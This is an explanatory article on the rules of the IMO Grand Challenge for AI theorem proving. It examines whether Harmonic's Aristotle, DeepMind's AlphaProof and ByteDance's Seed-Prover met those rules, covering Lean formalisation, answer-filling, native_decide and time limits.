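# The IMO Grand Challenge and whether Aristotle's 2025 result met its conditions

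## What the IMO Grand Challenge asks for

The IMO Grand Challenge, proposed in 2019, is to build an AI that can win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly contest for school students, by writing proofs that a computer can check. Daniel Selsam, then at Microsoft Research, and Leonardo de Moura, the creator of the proof language Lean, launched it with a small group of mathematicians and computer scientists. In 2025 the company Harmonic reported that its system Aristotle had solved five of that year's six problems with machine-checked proofs, enough for gold by Harmonic's own count. Whether that result meets the challenge depends on the founders' page of rules, which they never finished.

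### The contest and the proof checker

IMO contestants have 4.5 hours to solve three problems on each of two days. Each problem is worth up to 7 points, so a perfect score is 42. About half the contestants win medals, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3, so about one in twelve wins gold. The score needed for gold varies by year, and was 29 in 2024 and 35 in 2025. A jury picks the six problems only a few days beforehand, from a shortlist of about 30 new ones, as Marić and Stojanović-Đurđević explain in *Formalizing IMO Problems and Solutions in Isabelle/HOL* (2020).

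Lean is a programming language and proof assistant. A user writes a theorem and its proof in Lean, and the computer checks every step. Users rarely write out all the steps themselves. Instead, they write tactics, short commands such as "simplify this" or "argue by induction", which Lean expands into a fully explicit proof. The kernel, a small program at Lean's core, checks the expanded proof against the rules of logic and accepts or rejects it. If a faulty tactic produces a bad proof, the kernel rejects it. New proofs can cite anything in mathlib, a library of definitions and proved theorems built by Lean's users. The kernel cannot check whether a formal statement matches the English problem behind it, and much of the trouble with the Grand Challenge comes from this limitation.

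### Founders and hopes

De Moura posted the link to the challenge's website on 7 September 2019 on Zulip, the chat service that Lean's users share. The discussion is preserved in the Zulip Chat Archive as *IMO Grand Challenge* (2019). Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, replied the same day. He had "just laughed" when the question of computers and the IMO came up at a conference that April, but had since come to think that a Lean tactic might solve the occasional problem.

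*MiniF2F* (Zheng, Han and Polu, 2021), a set of 488 formal problems offered as a stepping stone towards the challenge, credits the challenge to six people: Selsam, Buzzard, Reid Barton, Percy Liang, Sarah Loos and Freek Wiedijk. *FIMO* (2023), a later dataset of olympiad problems, credits the same six. Neither citation includes de Moura, although he announced the challenge. The committee was informal. In the Zulip Chat Archive's *Team* (2019) thread, Selsam described it as a list of people who found the challenge productive and would help develop its rules and tools, and he offered to add anyone interested.

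Selsam's favourite comparison was chess, which had guided AI research for decades before IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion. By May 2021 Selsam had grown more ambitious, and in the Zulip Chat Archive's *The Aim and Timeline IMO Grand Challenge* (2021) wanted to make the challenge "the ImageNet of the 2020s", after the image-recognition benchmark that guided a decade of work on computer vision. Yet de Moura had told Quanta Magazine in 2020 that Lean would probably score zero on that year's IMO, and even in 2023 GPT-4 could not prove any statement in *FIMO* in eight attempts at each.

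### The rules and the reasons for them

The rules, given on a single web page titled IMO Grand Challenge, set a formal-to-formal (F2F) format. The AI receives each problem as a formal statement in Lean and must return a formal proof. Human contestants work informal-to-informal (I2I), reading and answering in ordinary language.

An early version of the page said the purpose of F2F was to eliminate the need for human judges. The mathematician Patrick Massot pointed out that IMO judges might not enjoy reading that, and the later version says the purpose is to remove ambiguity from the scoring. In the Zulip Chat Archive's *F2F* (2019) thread, Selsam explained that people should agree on the scoring before the test, since a verdict from human judges could be disputed afterwards. Joseph Myers, who later chaired the committee that selects IMO problems, wrote in 2023 in the Zulip Chat Archive's *Current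 status?* (2020) that the IMO does not publish its mark schemes, so an outsider cannot check a claimed score for an informal proof without help from someone who coordinated the marking of that problem.

The AI gets no partial credit. The founders did not explain this rule, but it follows from using the kernel, which either accepts a proof or rejects it. The AI can therefore score only multiples of 7, while a human can earn a few points for an incomplete solution. In both 2024 and 2025, an AI needed five complete proofs for gold. Four would have earned 28 points, one short of the 2024 cutoff.

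A proof also has to pass the kernel's check within 10 minutes, which the founders estimated is about how long a human judge spends on a contestant's solution. Selsam also wanted the limit to discourage the use of decision procedures. These are algorithms that, in some branches of mathematics, can determine whether a statement is true or false without any insight, and their proofs can be vast and unreadable. If such a procedure had won gold, Selsam would have attributed the win to a quirk of the test. The time limit allows these methods but makes them harder to use. For example, an AI that used Sturm sequences, a classical way of counting a polynomial's real roots, would have to include formal proofs of every fact it relied on about them, and the kernel would have to check those proofs within the same 10 minutes. If low-level proofs still passed, the organisers could shorten the limit.

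This raised the question of what an AI may cite without proof. Selsam at first planned a cut-down library, holding only theorems that human contestants may quote without proof and facts too obvious for them to mention. The Lean developers Scott Morrison and Mario Carneiro preferred to allow all of mathlib. Morrison thought a custom library would take a lot of work to remove material that was mostly irrelevant to olympiad problems, and Carneiro thought that finding the useful theorems in a big library was a skill worth testing. On 18 September 2019 Selsam agreed that everything would build on mathlib, with no blacklist, and said that any formal proof Lean could check in a "reasonable" time should count. That standard is looser than 10 minutes, and neither it nor the decision on mathlib was added to the rules page.

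The 2019 rules require proofs to be "checkable by the Lean kernel" but don't cover native_decide, a Lean command that settles a computation by running compiled code. A proof that uses it relies on the compiler as well as the kernel. Myers, in *IMO Lean formalization conventions*, would accept only proofs that rest on Lean's three standard axioms, which excludes native_decide.

The AI has 4.5 hours for each set of three problems, the same as human contestants. The rules set no other limit on computing resources, so a team with more machines can search more in that time. In 2021 Jason Rute, a researcher on AI and theorem proving, expected that a win with extravagant resources would start an argument, giving as examples a neural model costing two billion dollars and a solver left running for a month. Read literally, the rules exclude the month-long run but allow the expensive model. The time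 limit also seems to favour the AI slightly, because it starts from a problem that somebody has already formalised in Lean. Zheng and colleagues found that a trained person needs about 15 minutes on average to formalise a statement, though their set leans towards easier problems than the IMO's.

The remaining conditions require the AI to be open source, public before the first day of the IMO and easy to reproduce, and prohibit it from querying the internet. In the 2021 thread in the Zulip Chat Archive, Selsam explained that a winning method should advance the field as much as possible, which requires that others can rerun it. Selsam took the open-source rule to cover the entire system, so releasing only the trained model's weights would not satisfy it, but already doubted that every winner could comply.

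The release date stops a team from training on published solutions and makes it harder to enter quietly and announce only a good result. Myers later listed both among the abuses that the rules should prevent. The founders gave no reason for the internet ban, but an AI with internet access could search for the solutions. Ralph Furman, who was testing chatbots on the new problems in 2025, reported in the Zulip Chat Archive's *IMO 2025 problem statements* (2025) that xAI's Grok 4 had searched online for the problem and its solution.

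An AI that meets all these conditions wins if its points would have earned a human contestant gold.

### A problem with a blank in it

In many IMO problems, the contestant has to prove a given statement. In others, the "determine" problems, the contestant has to find a number, function or set and then prove that it is right. Whoever writes a "determine" problem in Lean has to decide whether to include the answer in the formal statement.

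Problem 3 of the IMO (2025) is of this kind. It concerns functions $f$ from the positive integers to the positive integers, and defines such a function as "bonza" if $f(a)$ divides $b^a - f(b)^{f(a)}$ for all positive integers $a$ and $b$. Contestants had to determine the smallest real number $c$ such that $f(n) \le cn$ for every bonza function and every $n$. The answer is 4. The Lean community's version in mathlib has the answer filled in, and runs roughly as follows:

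```lean
def IsBonza (f : ℕ → ℕ) : Prop :=
  (∀ n : ℕ, 0 < n → 0 < f n) ∧
  ∀ a b : ℕ, 0 < a → 0 < b →
    (f a : ℤ) ∣ (b : ℤ) ^ a - (f b : ℤ) ^ (f a)

theorem result :
    IsLeast {c : ℝ | ∀ f : ℕ → ℕ, IsBonza f →
      ∀ n : ℕ, 0 < n → (f n : ℝ) ≤ c * n} 4 := by
  sorry
```

The word `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing piece, here the proof. `IsLeast` followed by a set and the number 4 means that 4 belongs to the set and that nothing in the set is smaller. (The ℤ signs force Lean to subtract in the integers. In the natural numbers Lean turns any negative difference into 0, which would change the problem.) With the answer left blank, in the style that Myers recommends, the definition of `IsBonza` stays as it is and the rest becomes:

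```lean
def answer : ℝ := sorry

theorem result :
    IsLeast {c : ℝ | ∀ f : ℕ → ℕ, IsBonza f →
      ∀ n : ℕ, 0 < n → (f n : ℝ) ≤ c * n} answer := by
  sorry
```

There are now two gaps to fill, first the number and then the proof. Someone who already knows the number has a good idea of what to look for. One half of the proof must show that $f(n) \le 4n$ for every bonza function $f$ and every $n$. The function $f(n) = n$ is bonza and obeys the bound. Every other bonza function equals 1 at all odd primes and takes only powers of 2 as values; mathlib has both facts as lemmas. Setting $b = 3$ in the definition then shows that $f(n)$ divides $3^n - 1$, and no power of 2 that divides $3^n - 1$ exceeds $4n$. The other half must give a bonza function that reaches $4n$ for some $n$. One such function has $f(n) = 1$ for odd $n$, $f(2) = 4$, and, for every other even $n$, $f(n)$ equal to four times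 the largest power of 2 dividing $n$, so $f(4) = 16$.

A solver that isn't given the 4 can easily guess wrong. The function $f(n) = n$ suggests $c = 1$. The function that equals 1 at odd numbers and 4 at even ones is also bonza, and since $f(2) = 4$, it shows that $c$ must be at least 2. A solver that settled on 2 would spend the rest of its 4.5 hours trying to prove a false statement. Zheng and colleagues included the answers when they built miniF2F, and conceded that this leaves "at times, a much easier exercise". They also expected it to complicate fair comparisons between humans and machines.

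Requiring the AI to fill in a blank for the answer is the obvious remedy, but it lets the AI effectively cheat, intentionally or not. In Problem 3, the AI could define `answer` as the greatest lower bound of the set in the theorem. It would still have to prove that some constant works, but the kernel would accept the proof even if the AI never found that the smallest such constant is 4.

The founders knew about this within days of the launch. In the Zulip Chat Archive's *How to help?* (2019) thread, Floris van Doorn, a mathematician and Lean developer, first suggested giving the AI the answers, since finding them was not the hard part. Massot disagreed, saying that even the easy first problem of 2019 becomes much easier once the answer is known. Selsam insisted that "the challenge must include the finding part as well as the proving part". The group then looked for a formal test that would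 separate real answers from restatements of the question, but each idea failed or looked likely to. Van Doorn showed that requiring a finite set of solutions doesn't work, because an AI could prove that all solutions lie below some huge number, then define its answer as "whichever numbers below that bound are solutions". Chris Hughes proposed allowing only answers that one could type into a calculator, but Selsam feared this would be too strict, too lenient or both.

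They settled on having humans inspect every answer, a sensible compromise that later tools adopted. For example, Compfiles, a catalogue of formalised competition problems, has a checker that prints each answer for a person to judge, and its developers intended the checker as a possible grader for the challenge. But human inspection brings back a little of the human judging that F2F was supposed to remove, and the founders never wrote it into the rules. The published text says the AI receives "a formal representation of the problem", and both versions of Problem 3 fit that description, though the chat shows which one Selsam wanted. The difference is large for 2025, because all five non-geometry problems were "determine" problems.

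### An unfinished proposal

The founders described the page as "only a preliminary proposal for the rules" and promised to seek broad consensus on how to encode problems in Lean, but they never reached one. In September 2020 the mathematician Johan Commelin told a newcomer that the discussion of "find" problems had not yet produced a satisfactory answer. When the 2021 problems came out, Selsam wrote "Not this year" in the Zulip Chat Archive's *IMO 2021* (2021) thread, explaining that the team was still busy with Lean 4, a new version of the language, and with moving mathlib to it.

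By January 2023 Buzzard, speaking as a committee member, believed the challenge was not active. Selsam had changed jobs and now called formal methods "the underdog". Selsam argued in the Zulip Chat Archive that the formal route needed a lot of hard human work that nobody had much incentive to do, whereas models that reason in ordinary language kept improving as companies made them bigger. When a newcomer asked in November 2024 what the Grand Challenge was, Buzzard answered in the Zulip Chat Archive's *2nd AIMO Progress Prize* (2024) thread that it was "basically an inactive idea from many years ago". Rute agreed that it "never went anywhere" as an event, but credited it with inspiring the later projects to win IMO gold with AI.

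Myers tried to fill part of the gap in January 2025 by publishing conventions for stating IMO problems in Lean, with answers left blank. In the Zulip Chat Archive's *Suggested formalization conventions* (2025) thread, Myers noted that it was unclear whether anyone planned an F2F contest. That July Myers posted Lean versions of the new problems and argued that AI teams reporting F2F results should all use one common version, or else deserve criticism for making their results hard to compare. Rute doubted that Numina, the one group known to be competing, would use these versions. The next day, a newcomer asked in the same thread whether a winning system had to find the answers itself. Rute replied that "there aren't exactly rules here," but that people would be quick to criticise a system that didn't.

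## Aristotle at IMO 2025, rule by rule

Harmonic announced Aristotle's result in a live broadcast on 28 July 2025, twelve days after contestants sat the second paper. In the accompanying post, *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad*, the company released the full proofs on GitHub and wrote that they "did not require human checking", because Lean had verified every solution "down to foundational axioms". On a strict reading, this claim is true of only two of the five solutions. The proofs of Problems 3 and 4 rely on compiled code, and the proof of Problem 2 doesn't appear to be in Lean.

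### How Aristotle works

Aristotle combines a search for Lean proofs, a pipeline that splits a problem into lemmas, and a separate solver for geometry.

The search builds a proof one tactic at a time. After each tactic, Lean displays what is left to prove. A model with more than 200 billion parameters proposes the next tactics and estimates which branches are promising, and the search explores those more.

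Olympiad proofs are usually too long for the search to find in one go. The pipeline therefore drafts a proof in ordinary language, breaks it into lemmas, translates the lemmas into Lean and passes them to the search. When Lean rejects something, the pipeline uses the errors to write the next draft. For the IMO, Harmonic ran many copies of this loop in parallel, repeated it several times on individual attempts, and kept training the model while it worked on the problems.

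Problem 4 shows why the loop helps. The task was to find which numbers can start an infinite sequence in which each term is the sum of the three largest proper divisors of the previous term. One of Aristotle's drafts used "decreasing" for sequences that fall at every step, that never rise, or that fall at some point. A human marker could easily miss a slip like that. Translating the draft into Lean exposed the gap because Lean requires a precise meaning for "decreasing", and Aristotle repaired it while keeping the draft's main idea.

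Working in Lean also led Aristotle to unusual proofs. A typical human solution to Problem 1 uses the fact that a line crosses at most two sides of a triangle, which is obvious in a picture but tedious to prove in Lean. Aristotle instead used an algebraic argument about derangements, which are permutations that leave no element in its original place.

### The statements

Harmonic's staff translated the problems into Lean by hand. The rules allow this, since they don't specify who should write the formal statements. But a team that writes its own statements can phrase them, knowingly or not, to suit its prover. Furman wondered in the Zulip Chat Archive how much the wording would matter for Problem 1, and whether a version about natural numbers would be easier than one about lines in the plane.

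Myers had posted a common set of statements, IMOLean, on 16 July. On the evening of Harmonic's broadcast, Alex Meiburg, who had helped produce the company's proofs, linked to them in a Zulip thread titled *Harmonic* (Meiburg, 2025). Myers soon asked there whether Harmonic had tried to agree on shared statements with other AI teams, and why it hadn't let the IMO supply them.

Tudor Achim, Harmonic's chief executive, replied that there were no official Lean statements because there had been no official AI competition. Achim thought the IMO was the right body to organise them the following year. Myers agreed that the IMO had not run a contest for AIs, but believed it had been ready to provide Lean versions. Its chief coordinator had asked Myers about them at the start of the event, a few days before it emerged that all the AI teams wanted the problems only in English. If Myers is right, the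 teams were mostly responsible for the lack of a common Lean version, though Myers didn't say whether Harmonic was among those consulted.

A mismatch in Harmonic's files makes the formal-to-formal label a little less secure. Bhavik Mehta, another Lean user, found that the theorems in the solution files differed from those in the statement-only files, though he didn't say by how much. Myers asks that the two versions of each theorem be equal by definition, so that nobody has to argue about whether the AI proved the right thing.

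When Myers asked for the Lean statement of Problem 6, which Aristotle failed to solve, Achim posted it with the English text of the problem in a comment above the theorem. Myers's conventions require people to remove such comments before giving a file to an AI. If Aristotle received its problems in this form, it had the English as well as the Lean.

### The answers

The files Harmonic showed in its broadcast had the answers filled in, and Myers first asked whether Aristotle had worked in "easy mode". Achim said that a separate system had proposed the answers. The Lean prover received only the final answer. Achim shared nothing more about how the separate system worked, but Harmonic later described it as a language model that generated candidate answers with basic mathematical programming tools.

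Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, then asked Achim whether the separate system had written the complete statement files or had only proposed a numerical answer that people used in writing them. She also asked how long each system had taken. Nobody answered either question in the thread. Achim's only later post there was a reply to someone who asked when Aristotle would leave its test phase.

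Harmonic has since answered most of the first question by confirming that people wrote the statements and did no other formalisation. It's still unclear who put the answers into Lean. This hardly matters for Problem 3, where the answer is 4. But the answer to Problem 4 is the infinite set of numbers of the form $6 \cdot 12^a \cdot m$, where $a \ge 0$ and $m$ is a positive integer not divisible by 2 or 5, and a person or a program had to express that set in Lean. The Problem 6 statement has a blank called `_ANSWER_`, which suggests that Harmonic's staff wrote the statements with blanks and inserted the answers later.

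Harmonic hasn't explained how it chose among the candidates either. Aristotle could have done this itself, because it can refute false statements as well as prove true ones. For example, it found four false exercises in Terence Tao's Lean-based analysis textbook and produced a counterexample to each. If the choice was automatic, the two systems together did the "finding part" that Selsam insisted on, but if a person picked the right candidate, that person did some of the AI's work.

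### The native_decide proofs

Martin Dvořák noticed that the Problem 3 proof and both of Harmonic's proofs of Problem 4 depended on `Lean.ofReduceBool`, an axiom that `native_decide` adds to a proof. In effect, the axiom assumes that whenever a compiled program returns "true", the corresponding statement is true. Achim said in *Mathematical Superintelligence*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that proofs in Lean end up relying on three axioms, but these proofs also need `Lean.ofReduceBool`.

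Meiburg counted the uses of native_decide: one in Problem 3, four in the first proof of Problem 4, and 11 in the second. The calculations are tiny. The one in Problem 3 amounts to this:

```lean
example : padicValNat 2 8 = 3 := by native_decide
```

The statement is that the exponent of 2 in 8 is 3. The kernel can't compute this directly because mathlib defines `padicValNat` through a kind of recursion that the kernel can't unfold. Ten of the 11 uses in the second Problem 4 proof evaluate the same function, and the other evaluates a closely related function. In the first proof, three uses involve sorting a set of numbers, and one confirms that the set {1, 2, 3} has at least three members.

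The Lean developer Kim Morrison checked them all by hand the next morning and thought they were correct. Two were still "not reassuring". When run directly, their code hits an error and continues with a default value. Mehta traced this partly to Harmonic's own statement of Problem 4, which picks entries from a list with a command that returns a default when the entry doesn't exist. Myers had stated the same problem in IMOLean without that command, so Harmonic's choice of wording visibly affected the proof.

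Myers concluded that the proof was not formally verified because it needed Morrison's review. In Myers's view, a proof that a person has to read to make sure it's right is an informal solution. Myers accepted `native_decide` in a draft, where it can stand in for a missing step much as `sorry` does, but not in the finished proof.

Niels Voss, another participant, was more lenient and would accept the proofs if somebody could replace `native_decide` with an ordinary tactic such as `decide`, since the editing would be negligible. According to Meiburg, that swap works only for the set {1, 2, 3}, but other repairs look easy. For Problem 3, mathlib already has a lemma that gives the exponent of a prime $p$ in $p^n$, which should apply because 8 is $2^3$.

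Achim defended native_decide as "a very powerful tactic". He said Harmonic rarely found errors in it, reported the ones it did find, and updated Aristotle to avoid them. He added that Harmonic could turn it off for any run "with little reduction in performance". If so, Aristotle's mathematical ability depends little on native_decide, but using it still affects how far others can trust the proofs without reading them. In an exchange a month earlier (Myers and Rute, 2025), Myers had warned that AIs can discover bugs in whatever process checks their proofs during training. Relying on a compiler adds more code that could contain such bugs.

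The 2019 rule can be read either way. Lean 4's kernel accepts these proofs, but only by relying on the compiled program's result without checking it. The rule's purpose favours Myers's position, since the founders wanted a score that nobody would have to judge, and Morrison had to judge this one. Versions without native_decide would have ended the argument, but nobody from Harmonic posted any in the thread.

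The 10-minute limit is harder to apply, because Harmonic gave no checking times. Its proofs of Problems 1 and 5 are 96,000 and 98,000 characters long, while the longest earlier Lean solution to an IMO problem that Justin Asher could find had 47,000. Harmonic's files also contain `exact?`, a command that makes Lean search its library for a missing step each time someone checks the proof. However, the limit covers only the kernel's check, which is usually much quicker than running the tactics. Dvořák built everything without trouble but didn't report how long it took. Mehta found that the usual command for building the whole repository skipped the solutions, so a quick run of that command wouldn't show that they meet the limit.

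### The geometry problem

Problem 2 is a plane geometry problem, and Harmonic's *Introducing Yuclid+Newclid 3.0* credits two programs with solving it. Yuclid searches for the proof. Newclid, which Harmonic developed further with its original creators, lets people enter problems and writes the proofs in readable form.

Yuclid starts with a numerical diagram, a drawing in which every point has coordinates. It lists the geometric rules whose conditions and conclusions hold in the drawing, then tries to derive those conditions from the facts it already has. It also does algebra on angles and lengths. For example, it can turn a statement about perpendicular lines into an equation about squared lengths:

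$$AB \perp CD \iff AC^2 + BD^2 = AD^2 + BC^2$$

It then combines such equations by Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving systems of linear equations. If Yuclid runs out of new facts before it reaches the goal, an AI model suggests an extra point to add to the drawing, and Yuclid tries again.

None of this goes through the Lean kernel. Anyone who accepts the proof has to trust Yuclid's rules, its code and the version of the problem it received. Myers objected more specifically that solutions of this type take some facts from the diagram, such as how the points are arranged and which way the angles turn. In Lean, each of those facts needs a proof. Myers therefore classed these solutions, including one by Google DeepMind's geometry solver AlphaGeometry in 2024, as informal too.

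Yuclid's proof of Problem 2 doesn't satisfy the Grand Challenge's rule that the Lean kernel must be able to check the proof, because it is in another format. Aristotle surely did solve the problem, and nobody in the thread suggested that the proof was wrong. It consists of small steps that follow fixed rules, so a mathematician can check it more easily than a long argument in English.

There is no sign that Harmonic has a Lean version of its Problem 2 solution. *Part 7. Aristotle prover*, a tutorial that followed some months later, links to the company's plain text file for Problem 2 and describes its contents as apparently "a geometric deduction rather than a Lean script". When Harmonic later discussed the Lean code of its IMO solutions, it covered only the other four. The Decoder's *AI startup tackles bottleneck where people spend more time checking AI content* relayed Harmonic's claim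 that Aristotle was the first AI to formally verify all its solutions. The claim holds only if "formally verify" includes the output of a geometry program. Seed-Prover, ByteDance's rival system, has the same gap. ByteDance Seed published Lean files for the same four problems and a PDF for Problem 2.

Later versions of Aristotle can prove some geometry in Lean without Yuclid's help. In the tutorial, Aristotle proved two facts about a trapezoid by giving every point coordinates and reducing the problem to algebra. *Euclean* (2026), which describes a project that translates geometry problems into Lean, reports a larger test. Aristotle proved 25 of 100 randomly chosen statements and left 19 undecided, while the rest were false or badly translated. That is a respectable result, since false statements can't be proved, but it doesn't supply the missing proof from 2025.

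### The score

With the gold threshold at 35, Aristotle couldn't afford to lose any of its five solutions.

| What counts as a proof | Problems that count | Score | Gold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything Harmonic announced | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 35 | Yes |
| Lean proofs, including those with native_decide | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 28 | No |
| Lean proofs without native_decide | 1, 5 | 14 | No |

Problem 2 matters more to the result than native_decide does, although the thread spent more time on native_decide. Even if Harmonic removed every use of native_decide, Aristotle would still have only 28 points in Lean. Someone who accepts Yuclid's proof but rejects native_decide would count 21 points.

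### Time, the internet and openness

Harmonic's posts about the IMO give no running time, and Riehl's question about it went unanswered. The dates allow for a run of up to about two weeks, compared with the limit of 4.5 hours for each set of three problems. Running many copies in parallel would have shortened the run, but Harmonic also spent time repeating its drafting loop and training the model along the way. Aristotle may have met the limit on some problems, but nobody outside the company can tell.

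The posts also don't say whether Harmonic cut its systems off from the internet. With access, the Lean prover would still have had to turn any solution it found into a valid proof, which is hard. Access is a bigger concern for the model that proposed the answers, since a single search could have supplied them.

The openness rule requires the whole system to be open source and public before the first day of the contest. Aristotle was neither, so there is much less to dispute here. Harmonic published the proofs on 28 July and later released Yuclid, Newclid 3.0 and the algorithm that generated training data for the model that suggests extra points, but not the model itself. That model matters because Yuclid alone solves 17 of the 30 past olympiad problems in a standard test set and runs out of deductions on the other 13.

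With the July announcement, Harmonic launched a test version of Aristotle as an iPhone app for people on a waiting list. Its *How Aristotle Achieved its IMO Gold Medal-Level Performance* later introduced a technical report on the design, which helps others build something similar but doesn't let them rerun the original. By the time of the tutorial, anyone could register and send problems to Aristotle over the web, though the system was still closed-source. Achim had told the thread that trying it on a problem of your choice "will always be the best test". That's a good test of the current Aristotle, but the founders wanted outsiders to be able to reproduce the winning run.

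The early deadline was also meant to stop teams from hiding bad results. Harmonic hadn't said publicly that it would compete, so it could have withheld a poor score. Myers acknowledged that the company had disclosed its failure on Problem 6, and asked it to commit to disclosing failures as well as successes when it moved on to unsolved problems.

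## AlphaProof in 2024 and Seed-Prover in 2025

A year before Aristotle's result, Google DeepMind came within one point of gold using a Lean prover, AlphaProof, and a geometry solver, AlphaGeometry 2. ByteDance's Seed-Prover entered the 2025 contest by invitation and scored 30 points, five short of gold. Unlike Harmonic, both companies reported running times, which show how far Lean provers then were from meeting the 4.5-hour limit.

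### AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2

AlphaProof learned to prove theorems much as AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program, learned chess and Go. A position is whatever Lean shows as left to prove, and a move is a tactic, according to Rute's summary of a talk by David Silver, who advised the project. Rute posted the summary in the Zulip thread *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (Wieser, 2024). To create enough practice problems, DeepMind fine-tuned its Gemini model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, with many versions of each. Even a bad translation was useful, since AlphaProof could try to disprove it. Each proof AlphaProof found was used to train the model that suggests tactics. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) explains that training continued during the contest, with AlphaProof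 practising on variations of each contest problem until it could solve the original. DeepMind published the full method in Nature on 12 November 2025, almost 16 months after the result.

The IMO's organisers supplied the 2024 problems, and people translated them into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved Problems 1, 2 and 6, which all ask for an answer as well as a proof. Heather Macbeth, another Lean user, asked in the thread whether AlphaProof had been given the answers. Buzzard replied that it hadn't, or he would have been "ripping the claim to shreds".

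Problem 1 asked for all real numbers $\alpha$ such that, for every positive integer $n$, the sum

$$\lfloor \alpha \rfloor + \lfloor 2\alpha \rfloor + \dots + \lfloor n\alpha \rfloor$$

is a multiple of $n$. (The brackets mean rounding down to an integer.) Van Doorn guessed that AlphaProof had received something like this:

```lean
theorem imo_2024_p1 :
    {α : ℝ | ∀ n : ℕ, 0 < n →
      (n : ℤ) ∣ ∑ i ∈ Finset.Icc 1 n, ⌊i * α⌋} = _ := by
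  sorry
```

Eric Wieser, a member of the AlphaProof team, confirmed this. The underscore marks where the answer goes. Gemini suggested candidates, and AlphaProof tried to prove and disprove each one. Wrong candidates tend to fail quickly. For example, "all integers" fails at $\alpha = 1$ and $n = 2$, where the sum is 3. The right answer is the even integers. If $\alpha = 2k$, the sum is $kn(n+1)$, which is always a multiple of $n$, and the harder half of the proof shows that no other number works.

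DeepMind also wrote, in notes on the solutions quoted in the Zulip Chat Archive, that AlphaProof itself wrote the answers in Lean. AlphaProof therefore has a clearer record than Aristotle on what Selsam called the "finding part".

Some of the proofs are very odd. The one for Problem 2 begins with an induction on the number 12. The base case contains the substance of the proof, and the induction step takes one line because nothing is left to prove. Van Doorn thought a human contestant would probably still get full marks for it.

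AlphaGeometry 2 solved Problem 4 within 19 seconds of receiving a formal version, but its proof was not in Lean. Neither it nor AlphaProof solved Problem 3 or Problem 5, both in combinatorics. Myers and the mathematician Timothy Gowers marked the four solutions by the IMO's rules and gave them all full marks, for a total of 28 points, 21 of which came from the Lean proofs. The gold threshold was 29, and 58 of the 609 contestants reached it.

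The three Lean proofs took up to three days, and Google DeepMind gave no separate times for them. Buzzard asked whether anyone could claim a silver medal after spending three days on one problem, and pointed out that the students would have solved far more with that much time. Wieser answered that a medallist probably had to be human and under 20 as well.

AlphaProof followed the challenge's format on three problems, but it broke the time limit, and DeepMind hadn't released it before the contest. In November 2024 Rute noted in the Zulip Chat Archive that AlphaProof still wasn't open source. DeepMind's account doesn't mention internet access or how long the proofs took to check, though the proofs are public and anyone could time the checking. DeepMind kept its Lean statements of Problems 3 and 5 private because Wieser doubted that they added anything to the versions by Myers and the Lean user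 David Renshaw. Without DeepMind's statements, outsiders can't tell whether its wording made those problems harder.

Three days after the announcement, Myers listed in Wieser's thread what AI teams still had to do. They needed to do better than silver, use open-source systems, work within limits on time and computing, and handle geometry in the same language as the other problems. The 2019 rules already required all of this except the limit on computing.

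### Seed-Prover at the 2025 contest

Seed-Prover writes whole proofs instead of single tactics, and divides them into lemmas that Lean can check separately. *Seed-Prover* (Chen, Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes three levels of effort. At the lightest, the model revises each attempt 8 to 16 times in response to Lean's error messages, which takes an hour or two. The medium level does the same for each difficult lemma. At the heaviest level, the model first proposes about 5,000 conjectures, for example that an unknown function never takes the same value twice, and tries to prove or disprove each one. After some days it has several thousand proved facts and chooses a few hundred of them to help with the final proof. The facts it rarely manages to prove are often the crucial ones.

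Another ByteDance model, Seed1.6-Thinking, proposed answers before human experts translated the problems into formal statements, so Seed-Prover apparently received statements with the answers filled in. As with Aristotle, nobody has explained how the team chose among the proposed answers. The team ran the Lean search only on Problems 1, 3, 4 and 5, and gave no reason for leaving out Problem 6.

The IMO's deadline for all proofs was 18 July. ByteDance Seed reported an official score of 30 points (2/7/7/7/7/0 across the six problems) and later gave the time and length of most of the proofs. The last column below shows the times for Seed-Prover 1.5, which ByteDance ran on the same problems later in the year.

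| Problem | Seed-Prover, July 2025 | Length of proof | Seed-Prover 1.5, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unfinished after 3 days, done after 4 more | 4,000 lines | 16.5 hours |
| 2 (geometry, not in Lean) | 2 seconds | Not given | 0.01 hours |
| 3 | 3 days | 2,000 lines | 5 hours |
| 4 | 3 days | 4,000 lines | 8 hours |
| 5 | Within 1 day | Not given | 1 hour |
| 6 | Not solved | – | Not solved |

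By the deadline, Seed-Prover had the right construction for Problem 1 but no full proof, which presumably explains the two points. Its score is 28 without that partial credit, and 21 if the geometry problem is also excluded, the same as AlphaProof's Lean score a year earlier.

ByteDance's later descriptions sound better than the official result. *Seed-Prover* states in its abstract that its two systems took part in IMO 2025 and "fully prove 5 out of 6 problems". Five full solutions would have been enough for gold. The results in the paper are more precise, listing four problems solved at the contest and a total of five "post-competition". The fifth was Problem 1, whose proof took about a week in total.

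Seed-Prover met the format rule on Problems 3, 4 and 5, if the challenge lets a separate model supply the answers. It broke the time limit on at least two of them. It solved Problem 5 "within one day", which could be within the limit or over it. ByteDance published the July proofs, but its accounts don't mention releasing the system. They also don't cover internet access during the contest or the kernel's checking time.

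### Seed-Prover 1.5

The December system divides the work among three models. One writes a proof in ordinary language, and another turns it into a Lean outline made of lemmas. The third tries to prove or disprove each lemma, and can search mathlib and run Python code. It saves every lemma it proves so it never has to write the same one twice. When a lemma is too hard, the system drafts an ordinary-language proof of it and splits it into further lemmas. When a lemma turns out to be false, the system revises the outline. Chen, Chen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Seed-Prover 1.5*, report that this system solved as many IMO problems as the old one did at its heaviest setting, with much less computing.

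In its announcement *Seed Prover 1.5* (2025), ByteDance Seed claimed Lean proofs of the first five problems within 16.5 hours and a score of 35 out of 42. The 16.5 hours is the time for the slowest problem, so the team must have run the problems in parallel. The claim about Lean is wrong for Problem 2, which the technical paper credits to ByteDance's geometry solver. The other four proofs are worth 28 points.

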